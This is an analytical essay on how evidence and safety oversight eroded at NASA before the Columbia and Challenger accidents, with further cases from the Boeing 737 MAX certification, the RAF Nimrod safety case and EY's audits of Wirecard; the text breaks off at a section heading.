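On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds after the launch of Atlantis on STS-112, a piece of the left bipod ramp measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off. It hit one of the boosters and left a gouge three inches deep in the insulation on a metal ring. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly. Ron Dittemore, the Shuttle program manager, chaired the meeting that rejected their advice and instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy.

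NASA did not require an action to be finished before the next flight. The explanation for the bipod foam loss was due on 5 December, after STS-113's planned launch on 10 November. The deadline then slipped until after the planned return of Columbia's mission, STS-107, so NASA had scheduled two flights before it expected an explanation, which it had never done after a bipod foam loss.

The Board thought the schedule had probably influenced the choice. If STS-113 had slipped past early December, the crew it was due to bring home from the International Space Station would have exceeded a 180-day limit. NASA had also committed to launching a section of the station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Senior officials told the Board there had been no undue pressure, but many of their staff disagreed. By December, the program's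 managers expected to miss the date by one to two months.

Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the case for flying at the STS-113 readiness review on 31 October. He said that NASA had not changed the ramp's design or the way workers made it for about sixty tanks, and that every worker involved had more than twenty years of experience. In 112 flights, he said, lost foam had never caused damage that threatened an orbiter. He argued that the chance of another foam loss had not changed, so the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk."

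The claim about the design was false, because NASA had changed the ramp in that period. Even if true, it would have been a reason to worry, since the next tank would have had the same kind of ramp that had just come apart. An unchanged probability of losing foam would have been reassuring only if that probability was already acceptable.

The record of 112 flights was also much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the relevant question was how often a large piece had come off without disaster. NASA knew of only four ramp losses, including the latest. Even if each loss had a one-in-three chance of destroying the orbiter, four in a row would end harmlessly about 20 percent of the time (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔). The record therefore could not rule out a risk that nobody at the meeting would have accepted.

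The headquarters safety office, which was supposed to be a check on the program, estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramps would not shed foam on the next flight. The Board called the calculation "sleight-of-hand." The office counted only the 61 flights after the previous loss it knew of, which excluded three earlier losses. It also treated the two ramps as equally likely to fail, although only the left one ever had, and did not allow for missions without pictures. One loss among the 122 ramps on those flights gives about 99 percent. The Board's own figure implies about a 90 percent chance of no loss.

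Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, objected to part of the presentation. According to an email from Paul Shack, an engineering manager at Johnson, the tank project's representatives were "severely wire brushed" for writing that foam loss had never been a safety-of-flight issue, and O'Connor asked for a hazard assessment. The participants agreed to call the foam an accepted risk instead, which acknowledged some danger, and signed the certificate for launch. But nobody changed the tank or updated the official hazard report on debris. NASA's rules required a new hazard analysis when engineers changed a design, but did not provide for one when something went wrong.

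Because managers had assigned an action for the STS-112 foam loss instead of declaring it an anomaly, program rules did not require them to discuss it at the next readiness review, even while the action was open. The review documents for Columbia's last flight do not mention the foam.

Linda Ham attended the October review, where, according to the Board, neither she nor Dittemore questioned the rationale. In January 2003 she chaired the team managing Columbia's mission. On 21 January, with Columbia in orbit, she reread Smelser's charts and wrote to Dittemore that the rationale "was lousy then and still is." She was mainly worried about whether it would justify the next launch. She wrote the email eleven days before the accident, so hindsight cannot explain her judgment.

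### The Crater analysis

The foam that hit Columbia's wing came from the left bipod ramp, 81.9 seconds after launch. Engineers found the strike in film of the launch the next day, and the contractor that ran the Shuttle's operations classified it as out-of-family. Boeing's analysts worked through the holiday weekend and estimated that a piece about 20 inches long had hit the wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. They then used a formula called Crater to estimate how deeply it had penetrated the tiles:

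*p* = 0.0195 × (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × *d* × *ρ*₁^0.27 × (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3) ÷ (*S*^(1/4) × *ρ*₂^(1/6))

Here *p* is the depth of the damage, and *L*, *d* and *ρ*₁ are the length, diameter and density of the piece of foam. *V* is its speed at right angles to the tile, and *V*₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. *S* and *ρ*₂ are the tile's strength and density. For pieces of the same shape, depth is proportional to diameter, so a piece three times as wide should dig three times as deep.

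Apollo engineers developed the original equation in 1966 for tiny meteoroids. Shuttle engineers adapted it for tiles between 1979 and 1985 and mostly used it on launch days, to decide whether ice on the tank was dangerous. They had calibrated it by firing small pieces of ice and foam at single tiles. Nobody had used it for a Shuttle already in orbit.

| Quantity | Range in which engineers had validated Crater | Columbia analysis |
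|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length ÷ diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | Up to 810 | About 700 |

The foam's shape, density and speed were all within the tested range, which may have made the formula seem more suitable than it was. But the piece had 400 times the volume of the largest one tested. The engineers knew its volume was far outside the range, and because they used a larger estimate of the foam's size, they thought the factor was 640.

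The Crater formula predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tile. If this was right, the foam had exposed the wing's aluminum structure, and the heat of re-entry could burn through it. The analysts discounted the result because Crater had overestimated the damage in earlier tests, which led them to consider it conservative, and because it ignored a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile.

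The tile did have a tougher layer, but nobody had tested whether it would stop a piece this large. The argument that Crater overestimated damage was even weaker, because that tendency had been found only with pieces no bigger than three cubic inches. Nobody knew whether Crater would estimate too high or too low for a piece 400 times larger, yet the team used those tests to revise an alarming number downward. Doubts about Crater's accuracy gave them no grounds for concluding that the tile had held.

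The analysts reasoned similarly about the wing's front edge, where the foam had in fact hit. It was made of reinforced carbon-carbon, a different material from the tiles. A formula similar to Crater, calibrated in 1984 with cylinders of ice, predicted that debris would penetrate it if it hit at more than 15 degrees. One of the fifteen possible strikes the team considered was on the front edge, at 21 degrees. The analysts judged that foam would not get through at that angle because it is less dense than ice, and they did no further analysis of the front edge.

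The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it on such a large piece of foam. Boeing had just moved the work from Huntington Beach, California, to Houston, and he did not consult the more experienced engineers in Huntington Beach.

The team told the mission's engineering managers on 24 January that many uncertainties remained, but that its analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue. Three days later, a manager at Johnson asked several engineers whether they agreed. All of them did, though they still wanted photographs of the wing. The engineers, like the managers, had accepted the conclusion, even though they considered the evidence inadequate, so Columbia is a poor example of managers overruling engineers who knew the truth.

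### The reversal of the burden of proof

The team had reported finding no safety issue, which is a much weaker claim than that the orbiter was safe. Under the original requirement, any significant foam loss was a failure that the program had to deal with before flying again. The Board found that during Columbia's flight, managers required engineers to prove that the strike was dangerous.

Managers would not seek military images of Columbia's wing unless someone had a "mandatory" need for them. Engineers could have shown such a need by demonstrating serious damage, but they wanted the images to find out whether there was any.

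Before Challenger, the burden of proof shifted in one evening, and Robert Lund still took days to realize it. With foam, it shifted over about twenty years as the program reclassified strikes, each time for a reason. When a strike was classified as an anomaly, the program had to prove that the next flight was safe. When it was classified as an action, the program could keep flying during the investigation. Once a strike was considered "in-family", or within past experience, anyone with doubts about it had to explain why it was different.

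During the flight, managers tried to treat the new strike as familiar too. According to a log entry on 20 January, the debris was similar in size to the piece from STS-112, but by the engineers' estimate the new piece had about five times the volume, and it had hit a wing instead of a booster. When Ham discussed the analysis with her team on 24 January, she asked, "We've seen pieces of this size before haven't we?"

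Yet people in the program still knew that foam could destroy an orbiter, even though experience had taught them not to expect serious damage from any particular piece. On 22 January, Ham asked whether they could say that no foam was dense enough to cause serious damage. Lambert Austin, who was responsible for integrating the Shuttle's systems, replied "NO" and said that the program had never been able to rule out a catastrophe. Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist whom managers trusted, wrote that at 200 to 400 places on the underside a large enough hit could lead to the skin burning through. He expected a shallow gouge, because that was what earlier strikes of this size had left.

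### What repeated Challenger and what differed

Sally Ride served on both investigations and heard "echoes" of Challenger in the second. The Board concluded that NASA had never corrected the institutional failings behind the first accident, and that its decisions about foam and O-rings had "identical trajectories." In both cases, what engineers counted as normal stretched like "an elastic waistband" to include worse damage. The Board called this the normalization of deviance, adopting Vaughan's term. It rejected Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette because a player knows that the next shot might kill him, while NASA's managers did not believe that either problem might be fatal on the next flight.

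NASA made the booster joint's official rating more severe in 1982, whereas its classification of foam became milder. The Board overstated one part of the parallel between the two problems when it said that NASA had lowered the official seriousness of both, and that the joint had gone from Criticality 1 to 1R. An outsider reading only the official categories would have found a clear warning about the joint in 1985, but much less to worry about in the foam records of 2002.

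There was also less dissent about foam than about the joint. The Board found no series of increasingly worried memos like the ones Thiokol's and Marshall's engineers had written. Even after the accident, Dittemore told reporters he doubted foam was the cause.

Thirty-four people argued about the Challenger launch on one evening beforehand, when NASA could still have prevented the accident by waiting. Columbia's engineers had two weeks, and working groups at several centers exchanged analyses by email, but the crew was already in orbit. Ham told her team that they could not do much about any damage. If she was right, pictures of the wing would have had little practical value. But the Board later worked out a rescue and repair plan that might have saved the crew.

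This belief helps explain why managers turned down new evidence about Columbia, whereas managers before Challenger had mostly explained away evidence they already had. NASA's ability to collect evidence had also weakened. Five camera sites were supposed to track the Shuttle's ascent, but none gave a clear view of the impact. Two could not see it, one lost track of the vehicle, one had a badly maintained, out-of-focus lens, and one filmed only the top of the wing. The Board attributed the decline to years of cuts in budgets and camera staff.

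After debris hit Atlantis during launch in December 1988, Mission Control told the crew on the second day to inspect the damage with a camera on the orbiter's robotic arm. Columbia had no arm on its last flight, so a close look would have required a spacewalk or help from the Defense Department. Managers did not order a spacewalk, and they canceled the request to the Defense Department within 90 minutes.

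## Why senior decision-makers knew less than the engineers

Linda Ham stopped the request for military pictures of Columbia's wing without asking the engineers analyzing the foam strike whether they needed the pictures. Seventeen years earlier, Jesse Moore let Challenger launch without knowing that Thiokol's engineers had argued against it. Both had the authority to act on dangers that people several levels below them understood better.

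Vaughan calls the main reason *structural secrecy*, which *System Effects* defines as the way an organization's structure and its members' dependence on each other for information hide the seriousness of a problem from those responsible for oversight. She contrasts it with individual secrecy, in which somebody keeps bad news from the boss. Vaughan is right that the O-ring and foam damage was no secret at NASA, though she overstates this when she says everyone there knew about the problems, since Moore had never heard of the launch constraint on the booster joint. Senior officials had no independent way to judge how much the damage mattered.

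### How a concern shrinks on its way up

NASA and its contractors had to process 60 million components for each launch, according to Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*. Nobody at the top could follow more than a tiny fraction of that work, so officials relied on summaries, which they received in roughly this way:

1. The specialists who know a part decide whether something odd about it is worth reporting.
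2. Their manager turns their findings into a conclusion with a few reasons, for reviewers who do not know the part.
3. Those reviewers check that the reasons sound adequate and that somebody has dealt with the problem, and then summarize it again for the next level.
4. By the time it reaches the top, a concern that people have settled below is a closed item on a list, or is missing altogether.

Even if each summary keeps four out of every five caveats, which most people would consider careful work, only about half are left after three summaries (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

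Vaughan found that NASA engineers could use hunches and intuition in the laboratory but needed quantitative data to support a launch recommendation, so a worry that nobody could put a number on was unlikely to reach senior decision-makers. In 1985, some of the booster engineers, including those who protested on the eve of the Challenger launch, had serious doubts about the joint but kept recommending in formal reviews that the Shuttle fly. An official who had read the review papers carefully would have concluded that these engineers favored flying.

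### The O-rings in the flight readiness review

The flight readiness review was supposed to prevent this gap in knowledge. Vaughan describes it as an adversarial process in which people at four levels challenged the engineers' assessment of the risks. But the reviewers depended on the project for the data they needed to challenge that assessment. When one level accepted an assessment, the next level started from that acceptance. Until NASA changed the rules after Challenger, engineers took part only in the lower-level reviews.

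The handling of damage from the cold-weather flight of January 1985 shows how a concern weakened as it was passed up to senior officials. Roger Boisjoly had seen blackened grease, but Thiokol described the condition as "acceptable" in its report to Marshall. Level I then approved the next flight partly because of a "redundancy" that the joint had officially lost in 1982. Someone who knew the joint well could have objected, but the senior officials relied on the project for that knowledge.

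The Rogers Commission called this gap a failure of communication and blamed managers at Marshall for keeping problems to themselves. Vaughan thinks the Commission blamed individuals for a fault in the organization. The Commission was partly right, because Marshall's managers broke a rule by not reporting the launch constraint, and other managers might have followed it. But better reporting would not have been enough. In July 1985 the Level I reviewers heard about the failure of the nozzle joint's primary O-ring along with Marshall's explanation for it, and they approved the flight.

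According to Vaughan, engineers had never recommended against a launch the night before it until Challenger. She also says that some engineers on that night's call favored launching, and that all but two thought the analysis against it was flawed and unlikely to convince managers. Even so, Moore would have learned from a full report that there was an unprecedented disagreement, which he could have judged without understanding O-rings. He heard nothing about it because Lawrence Mulloy considered the matter resolved at his own level.

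### Three requests for pictures of the wing

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for pictures of Columbia in orbit.

Bob Page, who chaired the group that reviewed film of the launch, made the first request for images on 17 January, the day engineers noticed the strike. He asked Wayne Hale, a Shuttle manager at Kennedy who knew how to obtain military images. On 21 January, Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, phoned Lambert Austin to ask about getting images on behalf of employees analyzing the damage. That afternoon, the Debris Assessment Team, the group of NASA and contractor engineers doing the analysis, asked its co-chair, Rodney Rocha, to make a request too. He emailed Paul Shack, a manager in Johnson's engineering directorate: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

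The team was officially supposed to send its request through the Mission Evaluation Room, which provided engineering support during flights, to the Mission Management Team, which Ham chaired. Rocha's group went through the engineering directorate instead, largely because the mission's managers had taken no part in the group's work. As a result, shuttle managers saw the request as something the engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed.

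Austin and Hale each phoned the Defense Department, and by the morning of 22 January the military had started planning how to photograph the orbiter. When Austin told Ham, Ham tried to find out who had a "requirement" for the pictures. She asked several managers and a flight director, who all said they had not requested any and knew of no requirement. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, and NASA canceled the request at 8:30 that morning.

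Ham has said publicly that she did not know the team wanted pictures. This was partly because of the route the requests had taken, but she could have found out with one phone call. The Board also criticized managers for asking who wanted the photographs instead of whether they would be useful. Some managers doubted that military images would show enough detail. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could see, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had tried to find out.

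The explanation also failed to reach the engineers. They thought management had rejected Rocha's request, although Ham had been responding mainly to the calls by Hale and Austin. They tried to work out whether they had a "mandatory need" for the images, but when the Board later asked them what this meant, most shrugged. On 23 January, they considered adding a slide about the images to their presentation, but decided against it.

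Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and reminding his managers of the NASA safety posters that told employees to speak up. He printed it out and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. The next day Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to pursue the request for him. He declined because he believed the program's managers would not change their minds without definitive data. She raised it anyway with a flight director, who checked with a colleague and then wrote that he considered it "a dead issue."

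### From the briefing slides to the minutes

The Debris Assessment Team presented its results at 7 a.m. on 24 January to Don McCormack, who managed the Mission Evaluation Room. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. The team's slides covered five possible damage cases and gave results from Crater, a formula for estimating how deeply debris would penetrate the tiles. The engineers stressed that they did not know exactly where the foam had hit, and that the piece was far larger than any in Crater's test data.

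The Board concluded that the slides were so badly constructed that they minimized the main assumptions and uncertainties. The caveat about Crater undermined the team's whole conclusion, but on a slide such a caveat can easily look like one more line of supporting information. Engineers at the briefing thought managers had paid attention to the answer but not to the doubts about it.

An hour later, McCormack summarized the analysis for Ham's team without the slides. The records show how the description of the damage changed:

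| Stage | What it contained about the damage |
|---|---|
| Crater result, 18–19 January | Damage deeper than the thickness of the tile |
| Engineers' briefing, 24 January, 7 a.m. | Five cases, large uncertainties, no safety-of-flight issue shown |
| McCormack's spoken summary, from 8 a.m. | Possibly "significant tile damage," "a lot of uncertainty," no burn-through |
| Ham's restatement at the same meeting | No burn-through, "more of a turnaround issue" |
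| Mission Evaluation Room log, 8:59 a.m. | Apparently no safety issue, repairs likely |
| Official minutes of the meeting | No mention of the strike |

McCormack did tell the managers about the uncertainty. When he mentioned significant tile damage a second time, Ham asked what he meant, and he said that an entire tile might be missing. She asked, "It would be a turnaround issue only?" and he said, "Right." Nobody at the meeting asked a technical question or requested a written version of the analysis.

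The managers had reached their conclusion before they heard the analysis. Late on the evening before the meeting, a flight director had emailed Columbia's commander and pilot that there was "absolutely no concern for entry." At the meeting, about 25 minutes before McCormack described the analysis, another official reported that the crew had received this reassurance. Two days later, Rocha warned that Ham had probably left thinking the engineers had finished, although they were still analyzing a possible hit near the landing gear door. McCormack corrected this on 27 January, by which time the engineers had completed that last case and found no safety-of-flight issue there either.

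### Why the safety offices did not correct this

A safety office can give senior officials a second source of information only if it does not get its own information from the people it is checking. The Rogers Commission's chapter on NASA's safety staff, "The Silent Safety Program," criticized weak requirements for reporting problems, poor trend analysis, mistakes about how critical some parts were, and the absence of safety staff from important discussions.

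The Commission recommended a headquarters safety office with its own workforce and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up the office in July 1986, but without that authority. The safety staff at each center still reported to the center's director, and most of their funding still came from the programs they checked. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed this out and recommended central funding. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had still not introduced it by 2003.

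By then, the Shuttle program bought safety services from the centers, and its budget limited how much it could buy. The program manager had a safety staff of one. The head of Johnson's Shuttle safety division represented the center, the program and headquarters at the same time. Before every flight, he organized a safety review for headquarters, in which he was supposed to independently assess his own activities.

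The internal safety organization depended on the engineers for its data, and more money would not have solved that problem. Vaughan notes in *System Effects* that the organization could not run tests that might contradict the engineers, and that its staff did not hear of a problem unless engineers had defined it as serious. According to the Board, safety staff could either rubber-stamp the program's analysis or argue with people who almost always knew more. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, was independent of the program but inspected it only occasionally.

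In 1996, the panel reviewed NASA's plan to hand most Shuttle operations to a single contractor and found that it created no unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, NASA asked a separate team to examine the program. That team warned that managers were using past success to justify taking more risk and that the safety organization was not independent enough. Outsiders could see the general pattern, but the program could keep flying while it considered their advice.

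During Columbia's flight, safety representatives attended the meetings but said little. When Mike Card, a headquarters safety manager, raised the possibility of military images on 22 January, one safety official told him that the strike was "in-family." Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, left the decision to the Shuttle's managers. On 28 January, someone asked whether any safety staff had been involved in deciding that the strike was safe. According to the safety log, the answer was that an engineer had taken part in the analysis and agreed with it. The engineer's agreement added no evidence that the strike was safe.

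NASA initially told the Board that any employee could halt an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the investigators found that the program did not work this way. When the Board published its findings, Board member John Barry told reporters that "there is still evidence of a silent safety program with echoes of Challenger" (Berger, 2003, *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*).

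### Concealment, groupthink and inattention

Structural secrecy differs from concealment, in which somebody knows that information matters and deliberately withholds it. NASA emailed the video of the foam strike to hundreds of employees and also sent it to the crew. The closest thing to concealment during the flight involved Robert Daugherty, a landing gear specialist at Langley Research Center. He simulated landings with two flat tires, in case heat had damaged the wheels. He sent his favorable results to a wide group at Johnson, but shared the worst ones only with his own managers and a few engineers. The Board said it was disappointed by this, but did not accuse him of trying to deceive anyone.

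Groupthink, a term popularized by the psychologist Irving Janis, is the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress its doubts for the sake of agreement. There were signs of this at NASA. Members of the Debris Assessment Team told the Board that people who raised contrary views about safety risked ridicule from peers and managers. But the whole team agreed that it needed pictures, and it struggled to persuade a different group that it hardly ever met. Replacing Ham's team with more independent-minded people would have helped against groupthink. They would still have received the same spoken summary, although they might have asked more questions about it.

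Inattention, the failure to take in information one already has, explains more about Columbia than about Challenger. Ham had an email from Austin warning that foam could destroy an orbiter, and she heard McCormack say that the analysis was uncertain. Her team met only five times during the sixteen-day flight, although the program's rules required daily meetings. Before the Challenger launch, nobody told Moore about Thiokol's objections, so he could not have overlooked them.

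Even an attentive official learns little from verdicts alone. Level I cleared the Shuttle to fly in 1982, when erosion had appeared on one flight, and again in July 1985, after a primary ring had failed to seal at all. The verdict was the same, although the evidence had become much worse. Some approvals gave a brief reason, such as the acceptance in 1984 of "some O-ring erosion," and a careful reader could have noticed that this was new. But to find out how far the case for flying had weakened, an official would have had to ask for the damage measurements and the earlier reasons for accepting them, and then compare them himself.

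## Three things that can slip: the condition, the standard and the evidence

An official who compares this year's approval with one from five years ago may find that the approved item is in worse condition, that the acceptance criterion is looser, or that the evidence for meeting the same criterion is weaker. Only the last is erosion of assurance. People often confuse the three, partly because they tend to happen at the same time, but the signs of each appear in a different place.

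| What slips | On the footbridge | Where a council member could see it |
|---|---|---|
| The condition | A crack in a weld grows from one millimeter to two and a half | Measurements of the same weld in different years |
| The standard | The county raises the longest crack it allows from three millimeters to five | The written limit |
| The evidence | The inspector replaces ultrasound with photographs | A description of how he inspected the bridge |

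NASA mainly loosened its standard when it accepted O-ring and foam damage, because its engineers could see the damage and its managers raised the amount they would tolerate. It also lost evidence as its launch cameras declined.

Weaker evidence can also hide a change in the condition. Suppose a county's bridges have ten cracked welds and inspectors find 90 percent of them, so they report nine. Some years later there are twenty cracked welds, but a cheaper inspection finds only 30 percent, so they report six. The number of cracked welds has doubled, but anyone who reads only the reported totals will think the bridges are improving.

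### How auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors sign opinions on accounts that other people kept, so their profession has had to write down what makes one piece of evidence stronger than another. The American rules are in the PCAOB's *AS 1105*. (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States.) Its general ranking has four parts:

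- A knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than sources inside it.
- What auditors find out for themselves is more reliable than what reaches them through someone else.
- An original document is more reliable than a photocopy or a scan.
- Data from the company is more reliable if the company has effective controls over it.

On this scale, the footbridge inspector moved from direct to indirect evidence when he stopped sending technicians and relied on a painting contractor's pictures.

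The PCAOB also warns auditors that questioning a company's staff is never sufficient by itself, and that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. It treats reliability and relevance separately, because a genuine document can be irrelevant to what the auditor is checking.

The ranking is only a rough guide. It gives no way to weigh an original document from inside the company against a scan from outside it, and an independent source can lie. Applying it to an aircraft means asking who examined the design, who employed them, and whether anyone else looked at the results.

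### Reports that the reader cannot check in time

Weak evidence matters less if the person relying on it can easily check the claim. Some reporting, such as the bridge inspector's letters, is practically unverifiable because the reader cannot check it in time, even if an investigator could eventually establish the truth.

One reader may be able to verify a claim that another cannot. An auditor can usually check a company's bank balance by having the bank write to him, but the bank has no reason to answer a small shareholder. A claim can also become impossible to verify over time. A technician can test a weld until a builder covers it in concrete, and a bank statement may become unobtainable once the account holder stops answering letters. In each of the following cases, then, it is worth asking when the reader could no longer check the claim and whether anyone recorded the change.

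### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that American airliners meet its safety rules, but it lets Boeing employees make many of the necessary findings on its behalf, under a program called Organization Designation Authorization. When a Boeing employee takes over a finding from an FAA engineer, the evidence comes from inside the company instead of outside it, while the rule and the certificate stay the same.

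*Delegated to Boeing*, a press account reposted on a pilots' forum, describes how the FAA, citing a lack of money and staff, gave Boeing more and more of the work of certifying its own airplanes over the years. For the 737 MAX, the FAA's safety engineers first divided up the technical assessments, keeping those they considered more critical. Several FAA experts said in interviews that managers then pushed the engineers to speed up, at a time when the MAX was nine months behind its rival, the Airbus A320neo. People interviewed after a disaster may want to distance themselves from it, but the Transportation Department's inspector general had a similar concern. According to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), the inspector general concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not give the employees who acted for the FAA enough independence.

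Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, and both accidents involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down automatically. According to the inspector general's timeline, as reported by Insurance Journal (2020), Boeing officials mentioned the software to the FAA at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but concentrated on the larger engines and other differences from earlier 737s. Boeing later made MCAS considerably more powerful and, as AIN notes, did not submit certification documents on the changes to the FAA.

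The reporting on MCAS became practically unverifiable at this point. The FAA had the authority to demand data or run its own tests, but an engineer working from Boeing's submissions saw a description of an earlier, weaker system and had no particular reason to ask whether it was out of date. The FAA knew that it had delegated work, and its engineers had discussed which assessments to keep, but the certification documents it received left out the change to MCAS that made the earlier evidence obsolete.

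There is a reasonable case for delegation. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General began its criticism by acknowledging the FAA's historically excellent safety record. The inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, though HSToday reports that it blamed limitations in the FAA's guidance for what went wrong. Two senior Republicans on the House transportation committee, Sam Graves and Garret Graves, made the same point in Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), adding that the FAA and Boeing now had to reevaluate some of their assumptions.

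The defense answers an accusation of rule-breaking, but it does not show that the FAA had good grounds for its approval, since people can follow a procedure exactly while the evidence it yields gets weaker. The FAA's later conduct suggests that it saw the difference. It accepted the inspector general's 14 recommendations, and when it recertified the aircraft in November 2020, it had its own staff make the findings on the design changes, according to HSToday. It also made Boeing submit a document showing how the proposed changes would affect the aircraft's safety and the system that contained MCAS.

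### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The RAF had a safety case for the Nimrod, a documented argument, with evidence, that the aircraft was safe enough for its intended use. The British defense manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had prepared it, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of a government-commissioned investigation by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, severely criticized the safety case.

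Work on the Nimrod safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Many of those involved assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. The Nimrod Review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, adds that BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified," so it had classified and closed only about 30 percent.

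The assumption that the aircraft was safe explains how anyone could regard such a document as a safety case. An analyst who already believes this sees an open hazard as unfinished paperwork rather than a possible cause of a crash. The team was supposed to find out whether the aircraft was safe, but it assumed so from the start and would have reached much the same conclusion about a dangerous aircraft. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's judgment that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident.

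The Nimrod's thirty years of flying were some evidence of its safety, and people who had worked on the aircraft reasonably found that record impressive. But, like the Shuttle's record with foam, it could not rule out a rare catastrophe, and it was built up when the fleet was younger. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed "ignoring of age issues" among the faults of military safety cases. An old aircraft can be in worse condition than when it earned its reputation, so the Nimrod's condition and the evidence for its safety may both have been slipping.

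Haddon-Cave dated the outsourcing of the safety case to 2004–05, which is probably when the Ministry lost the practical ability to check its argument. He complained that the large quantity of paper industry produced was too long and obscurely worded, and that audits checked only whether people had followed the process. An official who wanted to test the argument about a particular fuel pipe would have had to redo much of the analysis, but anyone with the list of hazards could have counted the open ones in an afternoon. The gap was on record in BAE Systems' own labels, yet the document was still accepted as a safety case.

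The Nimrod safety case is a better example of weak evidence than of evidence that weakened over time, because in his Review Haddon-Cave criticised the work as bad throughout. He said the wider safety case regime had declined, having "lost its way" and produced "paper safety." He recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases," a name that does not presuppose that the system is safe.

### Wirecard: what the auditors accepted

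Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, is the best-documented case of auditors accepting weak evidence. On 22 June 2020, it announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing, according to ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, had issued audit opinions without reservations on Wirecard's financial statements for almost a decade.

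Wirecard said that in countries where it had no license to process card payments, partner companies processed them for customers it had introduced and owed it a share of the fees. By 2014 this "third-party acquiring" supplied half of Wirecard's revenue and three quarters of its operating profit (EBITDA), according to Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), written by accountants who examined EY's files for a German parliamentary inquiry.

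| Accounts for | What EY had to establish | What it had as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | That customers owed €11.3 million in a sample of debts | Customers' confirmations for 10 percent; memos from Wirecard's chief operating officer for the rest |
| 2016 | That a whistleblower's allegations did not affect the accounts | Mainly spoken and written statements by Wirecard's executives |
| 2016–2018 | That a trustee held large sums for Wirecard | The trustee's confirmations, plus screenshots and documents from Wirecard and the trustee |
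| 2019 | That a new trustee held the money | Account statements and scanned bank confirmations |

EY's staff knew the difference between strong and weak evidence. German auditors follow their own institute's standards, which likewise treat a company's internal memos as weaker evidence than confirmations from outsiders. In its planning slides for the 2016 audit, EY also ranked internal evidence below external evidence and told the team to back up managers' statements with other evidence.

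EY also noticed warning signs. For the 2014 accounts it took the unusual step of sending forensic specialists to check Wirecard's partners. One partner, PayEasy, supposedly owed €62.5 million, about 18 percent of everything owed to the group. A colleague in the Philippines found that PayEasy had left the address Wirecard gave, its website did not work, its telephone was always busy, and its latest filing in the official register was from 2011. Another check turned up a payment of €23 million on PayEasy's account, and the auditor noted that the payer was an unknown third party. Rödl & Partner found no sign that anyone had followed this up.

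### One week in 2017

In 2016, a whistleblower alleged that people at Wirecard had inflated the revenue of a company it had bought in India, and that the company's finance chief had offered an auditor money. EY's forensic team began an investigation called Project Ring, but for months it could not get the data it needed.

On 16 March 2017, Wirecard's auditor, EY, wrote to the company's chief financial officer that revenue booked in 2015 and 2016 lacked adequate proof, and warned for the first time that it might qualify its opinion. On 29 March, EY told the supervisory board, the body that oversees a German company's executives, that it would do so unless it received sufficient evidence on more than twenty open questions. Wirecard had scheduled its annual results press conference for 6 April.

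The evidence EY received was mostly explanations from the executives. On 4 April, the forensic team reported signs that someone had deliberately raised the Indian company's profit, and listed three other allegations as "pending." The audit team had recorded eight findings, and its answers to seven of them began "We understand from the various discussions." EY's own estimate of the revenue differed from the booked figure by 46 percent, but EY filed the calculation as supporting evidence. It signed an unqualified opinion on the group's accounts on 5 April.

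Here the auditors accepted a much lower grade of evidence within a week, without changing the criterion they had set, whereas most discussion of eroding evidence is about decline over years. EY also reused some of the memos vouching for particular debts from year to year, beginning in 2014, so a stopgap gradually became the normal proof.

EY kept emails, slides and meeting notes that record the change. Wirecard's supervisory board knew of the threatened qualification, but shareholders saw only the clean opinion. On 5 April, EY told the board that managers had not addressed matters that could lead to a qualification. The handwritten notes of that meeting end with the board's chairman expressing his pleasure at the opinion.

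### The trustee's letters

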